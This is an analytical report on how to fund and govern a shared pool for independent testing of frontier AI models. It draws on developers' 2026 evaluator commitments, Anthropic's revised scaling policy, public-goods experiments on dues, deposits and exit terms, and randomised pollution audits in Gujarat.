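Several AI safety researchers objected that OpenAI's outside assessors had far less access than employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved, and that none of the assessors can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded assessments, that assessors could ask to speak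 to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the agreement with Apollo also lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but compared the terms with Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six would stay for four months, and Transluce's first assessment would last six weeks. METR would study misbehaviour in a single large training run. None of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety practices, the first task in Amodei's description. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, had seen outside auditors negotiate for small improvements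 in access and recalled asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

A pool member that behaved like this would be withdrawing quietly. A firm hoping to free-ride would do this to keep the goodwill its promise had earned. But a firm that meant to keep its word might also start with a short, narrow trial, since the access exposes trade secrets and nobody has settled how such assessments should work. Seeing whether OpenAI widened the access after the trial would make it easier to tell which explanation fits.

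Some of the evidence is also consistent with developers wanting to influence or forestall a law. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord, and California sued the company the week of the announcement, according to ITPro. ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing it to do anything. A lawsuit over past conduct differs from a threatened law, but voluntary assessments might help with both.

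The leading developers have also been asking for regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a simple wish to avoid it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release, Hassabis wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision, and Altman wants an international forum that certifies countries and companies. Amodei's November essay outlined a law that would include embedded evaluators. Firms may still hope that voluntary action will lead to a law they find more acceptable. Axios notes that the three companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle certification, which smaller competitors would find much harder. Karpf (2026) similarly notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

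Promises about evaluators can't show how firms would behave in a funding pool, because announcing one costs almost nothing and the companies are not sharing the bill. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly, and is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If OpenAI ended its assessments, Accenture's budget at Anthropic would stay the same.

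### Anthropic's conditional pause

Seven months before that promise, in February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. Earlier versions promised to delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which credits the wording to Axios.

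PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy warns that developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace, and that responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. A firm in an assurance game would give this kind of explanation. The explanation also counts against free-riding, which predicts that a firm will abandon restraint when its rivals are showing the most restraint. But a firm that never wanted to pause would also have reason to blame its rivals.

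Pausing only if Anthropic has a lead is also different from pausing only if other companies show restraint. A conditional cooperator would pause if its rivals paused, even if they were level with it. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead is responding to how much it would lose by pausing, because a leader can lose some time without losing its position. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a lead reduces the loss from cooperating alone. They also expected close competition to make cooperation harder.

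The new policy did add some outside checks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the risk report if the company goes ahead partly because a model adds little to the risk that other companies already create. Anthropic can also use the reports to warn that the industry's total risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to continue.

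Critics thought the change would also affect other developers. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many observers considered the change a broken commitment, and raises the question of why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. Withdrawals spread this way in the assurance model, although no rival is known to have dropped a promise for this reason.

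Whether a developer would pause is little evidence of whether it would pay dues for shared testing, because the sums are so different. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million from a pause that its main rival also observed, and would lose $1 billion by pausing alone. It would need to be about 83 percent confident that the rival would pause too. If it would gain $20 million from a shared facility that the rival also funded, and would lose $20 million in dues if the rival didn't contribute, it would need to be only 50 percent confident, so it could reasonably refuse the pause and still join the pool.

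Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this pattern. It gave up an expensive unilateral commitment in February and made a much cheaper one in September, before any rival had agreed to match it. In his September essay, Amodei treated embedding evaluators as something Anthropic could do alone, but wrote that limiting the pace of development required coordination across the industry. Dues of $20 million a year are probably closer in cost to admitting evaluators than to stopping work on a model.

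### Two exits from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a forum in which companies, non-profits and researchers discuss the ethics of AI. Two of its members left in 2020. One was the Chinese search company Baidu, which had joined in October 2018 as the first member from China (Partnership on AI, 2018) and had left by June 2020. Baidu reportedly cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure (Knight, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*). The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021 (Slashdot, *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, 2020).

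The dues were small for a company of Baidu's size. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* cites a *Wired* estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars, while Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion. A $300,000 fee would have been about 0.002 percent of that. Experts thought the growing tension between the United States and China had more to do with the decision. But companies cut small expenses in a bad year, so the stated reason could still be true.

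Neither account says that Baidu doubted the other members would keep paying. Baidu may have been free-riding, since it could still read whatever the Partnership published. But the simplest explanation is that an American-led forum had become less useful or more awkward for a Chinese company. A pool for testing frontier models could lose a member for the same reason, whatever its rules on refunds and exclusion.

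Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership in October after a year as a member. Its resignation letter said that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, but the Partnership's members could not agree on them. Lyons replied that the Partnership worked closely with technology companies to change their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

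Access Now does not develop AI models, so its exit is not evidence about a developer's motives. Its complaint resembles those of the chip makers that left SEMATECH when the consortium's priorities moved away from theirs. The letter is also relevant to the third explanation. When a law becomes more likely, a company that fears it has more reason to stay in a voluntary body, but an organisation that wants it may leave. Access Now noted that more governments were becoming willing to ban these technologies, and said it would put its effort where it could achieve most.

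### What a working pool would reveal

In none of these cases did a developer withdraw from a pool for frontier testing. Developers have had little opportunity to do so, because the AI Safety Fund announced initial commitments instead of annual dues and the planned Standards Authority had not opened by early December 2026. The cases fit the assurance model somewhat better than simple free-riding, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI each took on some costs that they could have left to others. But the cost of a commitment and government attention explain much of the same conduct.

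If the Authority starts collecting dues, its first renewals will be more informative. The clearest test would be for one large member to promise several years of dues while nothing else changed. If the other members then tried to reduce their dues, free-riding would be the better explanation. If they made similar promises, doubt about one another had probably been holding them back.

Before the first payment, the founders could also use Fischbacher and colleagues' method to help tell doubtful firms from free-riders. Each of the five firms would privately state what it would pay if none, one, two, three or four of the others paid, and the answers would be binding. A firm that was merely doubtful would offer its $20 million only if the other four paid. A firm that hoped to free-ride on an $80 million facility would offer to pay if exactly three others did, and nothing if all four did. It might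 disguise this by making the same offer as the doubtful firm, but would then have to pay whenever the other four did.

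## Dues, deposits and exit terms

The founders of a pool may not know whether a hesitant partner hopes to free-ride, doubts the others or finds the price too high. They can write terms to address each problem, but a term that reassures a firm that doubts the others can also make it easier for a free-rider to leave, and strict terms may keep some firms from joining.

### How to divide the bill

Equal dues are simple, and they work if members gain about equally. In the cascade of withdrawals described earlier, firms A to E gained very different amounts, so E and then D owed more than the tests were worth to them. If each firm instead pays half of what the tests are worth to it, the pool still raises $100 million. The table gives yearly amounts in millions of dollars.

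| Firm | Value of the facility | Equal dues | Dues at half of value | The same formula after costs rise 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 20 | 35 | 40.25 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 25 | 28.75 |
| C | 38 | 20 | 19 | 21.85 |
| D | 24 | 20 | 12 | 13.80 |
| E | 18 | 20 | 9 | 10.35 |

After the cost increase that closed the equal-dues pool, each of the five firms still keeps 42.5 percent of its benefit. None would leave until the facility cost more than $200 million a year. A pays far more than an equal fifth of the cost, but that lower share would not have lasted long. Once E and D had left, A's equal share would have been $33.3 million, only $1.7 million less than it pays here.

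Dues in proportion to benefit also make it easier to agree on a budget. Suppose the operator proposes $10 million of extra tests, worth $15 million to the five firms in the same proportions as before. If each firm paid $2 million, D would get only $1.8 million in benefits and E only $1.35 million, so both would object. If they paid in proportion, every firm would get $1.50 in benefits for each dollar. This matters most when the least willing member can limit the budget. *Voting for Burden Sharing Rules in Public Goods Games* (Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm, 2014) describes an experiment with this feature. Groups settled on the smallest common denominator as their total, and a rule then divided that total into a minimum contribution for each member.

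It is hard to find out what the tests are worth to each firm. If A claimed they were worth $50 million to it while the others told the truth, its dues would fall from $35 million to $27.8 million, and nobody outside A could easily prove the claim false. Real formulas therefore use proxies that an accountant can check and that roughly track each firm's benefit.

SEMATECH based its dues on sales, with a minimum and a maximum. Sales would be a poor measure of how much a company benefits from shared testing if it earns most of its money outside AI. Suppose B also sells advertising and cloud services, and takes in 60 percent of the five firms' combined revenue. It would owe $60 million of the facility's $100 million cost, but the facility is worth only $50 million to it, so it would leave. A cap of $40 million would keep B in the pool, and the other four would have to raise $60 million for a facility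 worth $150 million to them.

Spending on AI is a closer proxy. Koivula and Tlaie suggested in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that companies pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimated that each of the top companies would owe between $10 million and $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund would grow automatically with the industry, and a company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. But a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending, so the formula would also have to count rent.

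Charging by use avoids the need to estimate benefits, but it discourages testing. Suppose again that $50 million of the facility's yearly cost is fixed and each model's tests add $10 million. If the operator charges only a fee of $20 million for each of five models, a firm will skip tests worth $15 million to it, even though they cost only $10 million to run. The fee for the other four models then has to rise to $22.5 million, which could drive away another firm. The operator would do better to cover the fixed cost from yearly dues and charge no more than $10 million per model. An even lower charge may make sense, because other firms and the public also benefit when a developer has its model tested.

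A dues formula may also influence what members think they owe. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* describes an experiment with participants who started with unequal amounts of money. It compared equal minimum payments, equal percentages and percentages that rose with wealth, and found that the minimums acted as norms. If a pool set only a cash minimum, its members might therefore think they didn't owe anything else, such as experienced staff or early access to models.

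### How many firms must sign

A minimum participation clause sets the number of firms that must sign before any of them has to pay. If the clause requires all five signatures in the linear five-firm game, a firm can no longer get $32 million by staying out while the others pay. It can sign and net $20 million, or refuse and get nothing. A firm that doubts the others will sign also knows it won't have to pay alone.

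The clause has a drawback, since it gives every firm a veto. One firm could demand free membership, and the others might agree because they would still gain after covering its share. A firm might also refuse for honest reasons, such as a shortage of cash. But if a firm expects the other four to waive the clause after it refuses, the clause no longer prevents free-riding.

The founders could require only three signatures, so that one or two refusals would no longer stop the launch. But three payers already form a stable coalition in this game, so the other two firms would have good reason to stay out. Each of the five firms might then wait for the others to sign.

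Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods*, describe setting up an institution as a second social dilemma, because firms can free-ride on that work as well as on what the institution provides. They tested three rules: everyone must take part, only some members must take part, or everyone is asked first and fewer are accepted if that fails. They write that unanimity is the most effective rule once it is established.

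Whether trying for unanimity first is a safe compromise depends on what happens after a refusal. A firm that refuses the unanimous deal gives up $20 million. If the fallback is a pool of three, the firm gets $24 million if it ends up outside the pool and $4 million if it ends up inside, so refusing pays only if it is more than 80 percent sure of staying outside. If the fallback is a pool of four, the firm gets $32 million outside or $12 million inside, and refusing pays at anything above 40 percent. The pool of four would do more testing, but it also gives a firm more to gain by refusing the unanimous deal. If the members agreed to choose the outsiders by lot, no firm would gain by refusing in either case.

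Nicklisch and Fischer, in *Ex Interim Voting*, tested another way of using a veto. Participants chose their contributions, saw what everyone had offered, and then voted on whether to go ahead. If the vote failed, they got their money back minus a fee. Contributions were highest when approval had to be unanimous, but the results for efficiency were mixed. An AI testing pool could hold a similar vote after each firm disclosed how much money, staff and model access it was offering, although rejecting a budget could delay urgent tests.

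### Deposits that members can lose

Members that sign a funding agreement may still not pay, particularly if they can't rely on a court to enforce it. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) proposed a two-stage mechanism for such cases in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*. Every member first pays a deposit to a neutral institution. If all do, the institution refunds each member that then makes the agreed contribution and keeps the deposits of those that don't. If any member refuses to pay a deposit, the institution refunds the others, and members are left to contribute without deposits, which none of them has reason to do.

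In their model, a player who contributes *c* ends up with

*e* − *ac* + *bC*,

where *e* is the player's initial money, *C* is everyone's total contribution, *a* is the cost of contributing one unit, and *b* is what each unit returns to the player. Withholding the whole contribution saves (*a* − *b*)*c*, so the deposit has to be larger than that. In the linear five-firm game, each dollar of dues costs a firm a dollar and returns 40 cents. The deposit must therefore exceed (1 − 0.4) × $20 million, or $12 million.

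A deposit of $15 million is enough, as the table shows in millions of dollars.

| One firm's choice | Other four pay | Other four don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its dues | 20 | −12 |
| Doesn't pay, and had no deposit | 32 | 0 |
| Doesn't pay, and loses its deposit | 17 | −15 |

Once all five deposits are in place, each firm does best by paying, whatever the others do. The mechanism therefore addresses both free-riding and doubt about whether others will pay during the period it covers.

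Firms can still doubt at the first stage whether the others will pay deposits. If two refuse, the other three cannot start the scheme. Gerber and Wichardt show that if the institution keeps a small fee, there are exactly two equilibria that rational players could sustain, one in which everyone pays a deposit and one in which nobody does. But the risk is much smaller than in the assurance game. With a 1 percent fee on $15 million, a firm risks $150,000 to gain nearly $20 million. Paying is worthwhile if there is at least a 0.75 percent chance that all four others will pay. If they decide independently, each needs to be only about 29 percent likely to do so.

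Gerber and Wichardt argue that the institution can be fairly weak because it already holds the deposits. It only has to keep a forfeited deposit, which is easier than collecting a fine, and it can require each member to prove that it has contributed. A bank could fill this role for an AI testing pool if the contract defined a contribution precisely. The definition could include a deadline for handing over a model, so that a developer could lose its deposit for delivering late.

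The members also have to decide what happens to forfeited money. If they spend it on the facility, the firm that stopped paying would get back 40 cents of benefits for every dollar it lost. A $15 million deposit would then cost the firm only $9 million, less than the $12 million it gained by not paying. To deter nonpayment, the deposit would have to exceed $20 million, more than a year's dues. Dividing forfeited money among the members that paid would preserve the full penalty. But those members would then profit from declaring a rival in default, so someone else should judge disputes.

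Deposits tie up money as well. A firm needs more than $32 million at the start of the year to cover its dues and a sufficient deposit, and a $15 million deposit costs $1.2 million a year if the firm could earn 8 percent on the money elsewhere. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large project into smaller steps and reusing the deposits. With quarterly dues of $5 million, a deposit just above $3 million would be enough. But that deposit would secure only the next quarter's dues, and a quarter is too short a time for hiring specialists.

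A deposit also can't make membership worth more to a firm. In the unequal pool, C left when its equal share of the costs exceeded its benefit by about $300,000 a year. It would have stayed another year if leaving had meant losing a $15 million deposit. But after paying its share for that year, it would have taken its deposit back and left.

### Members who punish at their own expense

Without a deposit, members must decide whether to penalise a firm that stops paying. Earlier calculations suggested that they often won't, because closing the facility would hurt them too. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested whether people punish anyway. Fehr and Gächter put 112 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to everyone in the group, as in the five-firm example.

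In one version, students saw what each of the others had given and could assign them punishment points. Each point reduced the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher one token, but ten points for the same person cost 30. If all four students contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44. One point from each of the other three would reduce that 44 to 30.8, which is less than the student would have earned by contributing.

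Many students spent tokens on punishment, which a purely selfish student would never have done, least of all in the last round. Contributions rose sharply. These are the average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Ten rounds, no punishment | Ten rounds, punishment possible | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
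| New members each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The further a student's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points the student received. In groups whose members stayed the same, students punished after giving less than their full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time. Punishment lowered these groups' earnings until the fourth round, but by the last round they were earning about 20 percent more than they would have without it.

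The experiment makes a threat to stop testing for a free-rider more believable, because people may carry out a threat even when it costs them money. But an angry student could act alone, whereas a chief executive might have to persuade a board to give up a $12 million gain. Some students also punished others who had contributed more than average, and their questionnaire answers suggested revenge as one possible reason. Competing developers have many ways to retaliate outside a testing pool. A deposit is safer because members agree on the penalty before anyone breaks the rules and don't have to punish each other.

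### Long pledges, notice and exit fees

An enforceable five-year pledge keeps a firm from leaving until the pledge expires, unless the firm goes bankrupt. If all five firms sign on the same day, their $100 million comes up for renewal all at once. Staggering the pledges so that one expires each year limits the amount at risk in any one year to $20 million.

The effect of staggered pledges on renewal, like that of any reliable promise to pay, depends on how many payments the facility needs. A firm whose pledge is ending knows that the other four are still bound to pay, so it gains by renewing if the facility needs all five payments and by leaving if four are enough.

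Staggered pledges also slow the members' response to a free-rider. In the repeated linear game, a firm would keep paying if it valued next year's dollar at 38 cents or more, because the others would all stop a year after it did. With staggered five-year pledges, the others can stop only one at a time, so a firm that leaves gets $32 million in the first year, then $24 million, $16 million and $8 million. It will stay only if it values next year's dollar at about 65 cents or more. Most healthy companies would still value it that highly, but a firm that might soon run out of money could value it less.

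Notice periods are less demanding. A firm that must give a year's notice pays another $20 million after deciding to leave, and the operator has time to find a new member or cancel contracts. SEMATECH required two years' notice, which allowed members to negotiate with companies that planned to leave. Notice mainly protects against sudden shortfalls, because a firm can still free-ride once the period ends.

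The members could close this gap by allowing matching notice. If one firm gave notice, each of the others would have 30 days to give notice expiring on the same date. A free-rider could no longer count on a year of tests at the others' expense. But if the members doubted each other, one notice could lead to five, and the facility would close when it might have survived the first departure.

An exit fee has to be very large to deter free-riding by itself. If a firm expects the other four to keep paying indefinitely, it gains $12 million a year by leaving. If it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, those gains are worth $120 million, or six years' dues, and the fee would have to be at least that large to deter it. Few firms would sign such a contract, so it is more practical to exclude firms that leave and charge them a smaller fee to cover the costs they leave behind. If the facility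 has $30 million of contracts that it can't cancel, a departing firm could owe a fifth of that, or $6 million.

### What a reserve buys

A reserve gives the operator time to adjust after a firm leaves. The five-firm facility spends $100 million a year, or about $8.3 million a month. If one member leaves and the others keep paying $20 million a year each, the shortfall is about $1.7 million a month. The table shows how long a reserve would cover that shortfall.

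| Reserve | One of five leaves | Two leave | All five leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| $25 million | 15 months | 7.5 months | 3 months |
| $50 million | 30 months | 15 months | 6 months |

An extra $2 million a year from each member would build a $25 million reserve in two and a half years. The reserve and a year's notice would together give the operator 27 months to replace one departing member without losing staff. The remaining firms would also have less reason to leave quickly, because their dues would not rise at once.

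But the reserve also helps free-riders. If the facility needs all $100 million and has no reserve, a firm that leaves loses its $40 million benefit at once. A $20 million reserve keeps the facility open for another year, so the firm can benefit from that year's tests without paying. The operator should exclude the firm from those tests where possible, and the contract should not let it withdraw its share of the reserve.

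An endowment would go further by paying for the work out of investment income. At a return of 4 percent after inflation, it would take $500 million to replace one firm's dues forever and $2.5 billion, or 25 years of dues paid in advance, to replace all five. Members leaving would pose little threat to a facility with that much money, but members would also have little influence left if it became slow or wasteful. Its income could still fall short if testing costs grew faster than its investments.

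### When strict terms keep firms out

Every restriction on leaving makes joining riskier. Suppose a firm pays $20 million a year for tests worth $24 million to it. It expects to stay for five years, but it may build its own laboratory in the first year, and the shared tests would then be worth only $5 million a year from the second year on. If it can leave freely, it can't lose money by joining. If it must give a year's notice, it should join only if the chance of building the laboratory is below about 65 percent. That limit falls to 43 percent with two years' notice and 26 percent with a binding five-year pledge.

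A firm whose benefit starts at $40 million is much harder to discourage. It would accept the five-year pledge as long as the chance of the same laboratory reducing that benefit to $5 million was below 71 percent. Strict terms therefore tend to exclude firms that gain little from membership, which are also the most likely to leave. The founders may welcome this because it makes their budget more reliable, but it is less welcome for the public if a firm that stays out builds dangerous models.

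Strict terms can also trap a firm that no longer wants to belong. It may quietly stop participating while still paying its dues on time, and the other members are then less likely to notice a problem than if it had left openly.

For a new pool, a year's notice and a reserve seem better than a long lock-in. They protect the facility's staff without requiring firms to predict their needs five years ahead. Members could make longer pledges after a year or two, when they know what the tests are worth. The contract could also let a firm leave early for specified reasons that a free-rider would find hard to fake, such as giving up frontier development.

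### Paying in computing power and model credits

A company can also contribute its own products. In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government will provide £100 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models, according to the government's description in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

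Earlier that month, Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reported. The company said it would provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and the rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

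Both arrangements show what AI companies are willing to give, though neither is a pool for testing frontier models and no donor's promise depends on another's payment. A credit can cost the developer much less than its face value, which makes the companies' generosity hard to measure. Suppose running a model costs its developer 40 pence for every pound it charges customers. Credits worth £100 million would then cost it £40 million, or less if its computers would otherwise have stood idle or if the laboratory didn't use all the credits. But a developer with more customers than it can serve might give up nearly £100 million in sales.

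Even at face value, Anthropic's £100 million pledge is small for the company. It is worth about $134 million at CNA's exchange rate, or roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's operating expenses the previous year, which CNA reported were more than $12 billion. Anthropic may also gain future business if the laboratory builds its tools around the donated models.

Credits are much less useful than cash to the organisation that receives them, because it can't use them to pay biologists, rent a secure building or hire an independent evaluator. Suppose the five-firm facility spends $60 million a year on staff, buildings and security and $40 million on computing. If two firms pay their dues in credits, the other three provide exactly the cash it needs. If a third firm switches to credits, dues still total $100 million on paper, but the facility is $20 million short of cash and has $20 million more in credits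 than it can use.

The British laboratory is less exposed to this risk because the government is providing the cash, so it could still pay its scientists if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped giving credits. But it can't freely spend the full headline total of up to £300 million, since two-thirds of that is credits or other services.

Credits can also limit independent work. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reported that the laboratory is to spend the credits on the donors' own AI models. A testing facility could not use one donor's credits to examine a rival's model. If it ran its tests on the donor's computers, the donor might also see questions that the facility wanted to keep secret. Nvidia's computing power is more flexible, because researchers can use it to run any suitable model they have a copy of, but it can't pay their salaries either.

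A member that pays in kind can give less without openly breaking its promise. If it raised its prices by 25 percent, £100 million of credits would buy a fifth less work. It could also supply an older model or respond slowly to requests for help. A pool that accepted credits would therefore do better to specify the amount of computing and which models it could use. The pool could also limit credits to what it would otherwise spend on computing, and value them at their cost to the donor instead of their list price.

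Cash can't replace access to unreleased models. The pool could ask firms for that access in addition to dues, with a deadline enforced by a deposit. A firm then couldn't offer access instead of paying the staff who do the testing.

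## Who controls the results and who may join

A member can weaken a testing body without leaving it. If the member that contributes the most money expects a bad result, it may ask the operator for an easier test, a delay or a private report. The operator may agree because it needs that member's money to pay salaries next year. This pressure would not show up in the accounts or the membership list.

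### What a threat to leave can buy

How much a member can demand depends largely on its share of the budget. In the equal five-firm pool, if one firm left, each of the others would pay $5 million more in dues. To avoid that, each would accept softer tests that reduced its $40 million benefit by up to $5 million, or one eighth.

Now suppose one large firm gets $100 million in benefits and pays half the budget, while the other four each get $25 million and pay $12.5 million. If the large firm left, the others' dues would double to $25 million each, which is all the facility is worth to them. To keep the large firm from leaving, they would accept tests that had lost up to half their value.

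| Largest member's share | Others' dues now | Others' dues if it leaves | Loss of value they would accept to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $25 million | 12.5% |
| 50% | $12.5 million | $25 million | 50% |

These figures assume that the facility costs the same to run after the firm leaves. They also leave out the operator's fears for its staff, which might make it concede sooner.

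The threat to leave has to be believable, though. If the operator would shut out a firm that left, the large firm would lose a net gain of $50 million a year, so it wouldn't leave over a finding that cost it $5 million. A finding that delayed a major release could cost far more. Leaving can't undo the damage once the facility has published the finding, so a member has the most influence before publication.

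Credit ratings offer some evidence that influence grows with the money at stake. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake.

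AI evaluators already feel some of this pressure. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

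### Which decisions members should make

Members have more reason to stay if they have some control over the work. LSI Logic and Harris left SEMATECH after its work moved away from what they needed. But customers and legislators can trust a test less if the tested companies helped decide who passed, and members don't benefit from certificates that nobody believes.

The founders can ease this conflict by giving members a say in some decisions but not others. Members could vote on the total budget, the dues formula and the broad dangers to study next. Independent directors and staff could set the pass marks, choose the evaluators and publish the findings. Members would still have some influence over testing, because a member that can cut the biology budget can also weaken the biology tests.

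Hassabis's proposal for a board with an independent majority would help, but how much depends largely on who appoints the independent directors. On a board of nine, five independent directors can outvote four from member companies. But if the companies choose those five and decide every two years whether to reappoint them, the directors have a reason to please the companies and are less independent as a result. A single long term, with nominations from outside the industry, would weaken that incentive.

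It may also be hard to find experts without ties to the companies. 李 reports that the planned Standards Authority's working group had discussed Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers, although it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Barnes founded and runs METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's testing office. Both know the subject well, but the Authority would need rules for when an adviser with such ties must step aside.

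Other proposals would bring in people from outside the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run their common fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' offer of a common standards process only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

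Voting rules matter most when dues are unequal. If votes are proportional to dues, a firm that pays half the budget can block any decision that needs a majority, and it needs only one ally to win a vote. If every member has one vote, the other four members can spend the large firm's $50 million on tests that suit them, and it may leave. A budget could instead require two majorities, one of members and one weighted by dues. If the two votes disagreed, last year's budget would continue, so a large payer couldn't cut off the facility's funding by blocking a new budget.

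The timing of the budget also affects how much pressure a payer can put on the facility. If members settle next year's dues in October, while the facility is testing a model that the largest payer hopes to release in December, the operator has to negotiate over money and findings at the same time. If members had already paid for the next year, that payer could threaten only the budget after that. The facility should also set its pass marks before the model arrives, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the score.

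### Publishing findings without exposing secrets

A facility has to keep some details of its tests secret, but if publication requires the developer's approval, the developer can suppress a bad result. The facility could instead publish a short verdict on a fixed date, along with a list of the tests it ran and any access the developer refused. It would send the dangerous details only to the developer and the government.

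Developers also have legitimate trade secrets. The facility could give a developer ten days to identify secrets in a draft, and an independent reviewer could then decide what to remove. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds such as intellectual property. If the tested company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can use that protection to avoid scrutiny.

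Members also need protection from each other. A director who works for one developer should not see another's unpublished results, or even the testing schedule, which would reveal when rivals plan to release their models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect companies' property. They also propose protecting assessors with a confidential channel for reporting interference and with penalties for companies that retaliate.

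### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on assigning evaluators comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who took readings on about one day in each of three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the readings they reported.

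Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. From a sample of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, instead of letting plants choose and pay their own. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when or where they would happen.

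In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

At the end of the second year, the researchers ordered back-checks at plants in both systems to see how honest the auditors had been. The table shows how often readings for airborne particles fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

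| Who took the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met the particle limit, but 59 percent of back-checks showed levels above it. Across all pollutants, 56 percent of back-checks at these plants met the standards, while auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often. The new system reduced this false reporting by 23 points, or about 80 percent.

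Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new system than at those they audited under the old one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audit visits. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest punishment if audits were accurate because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

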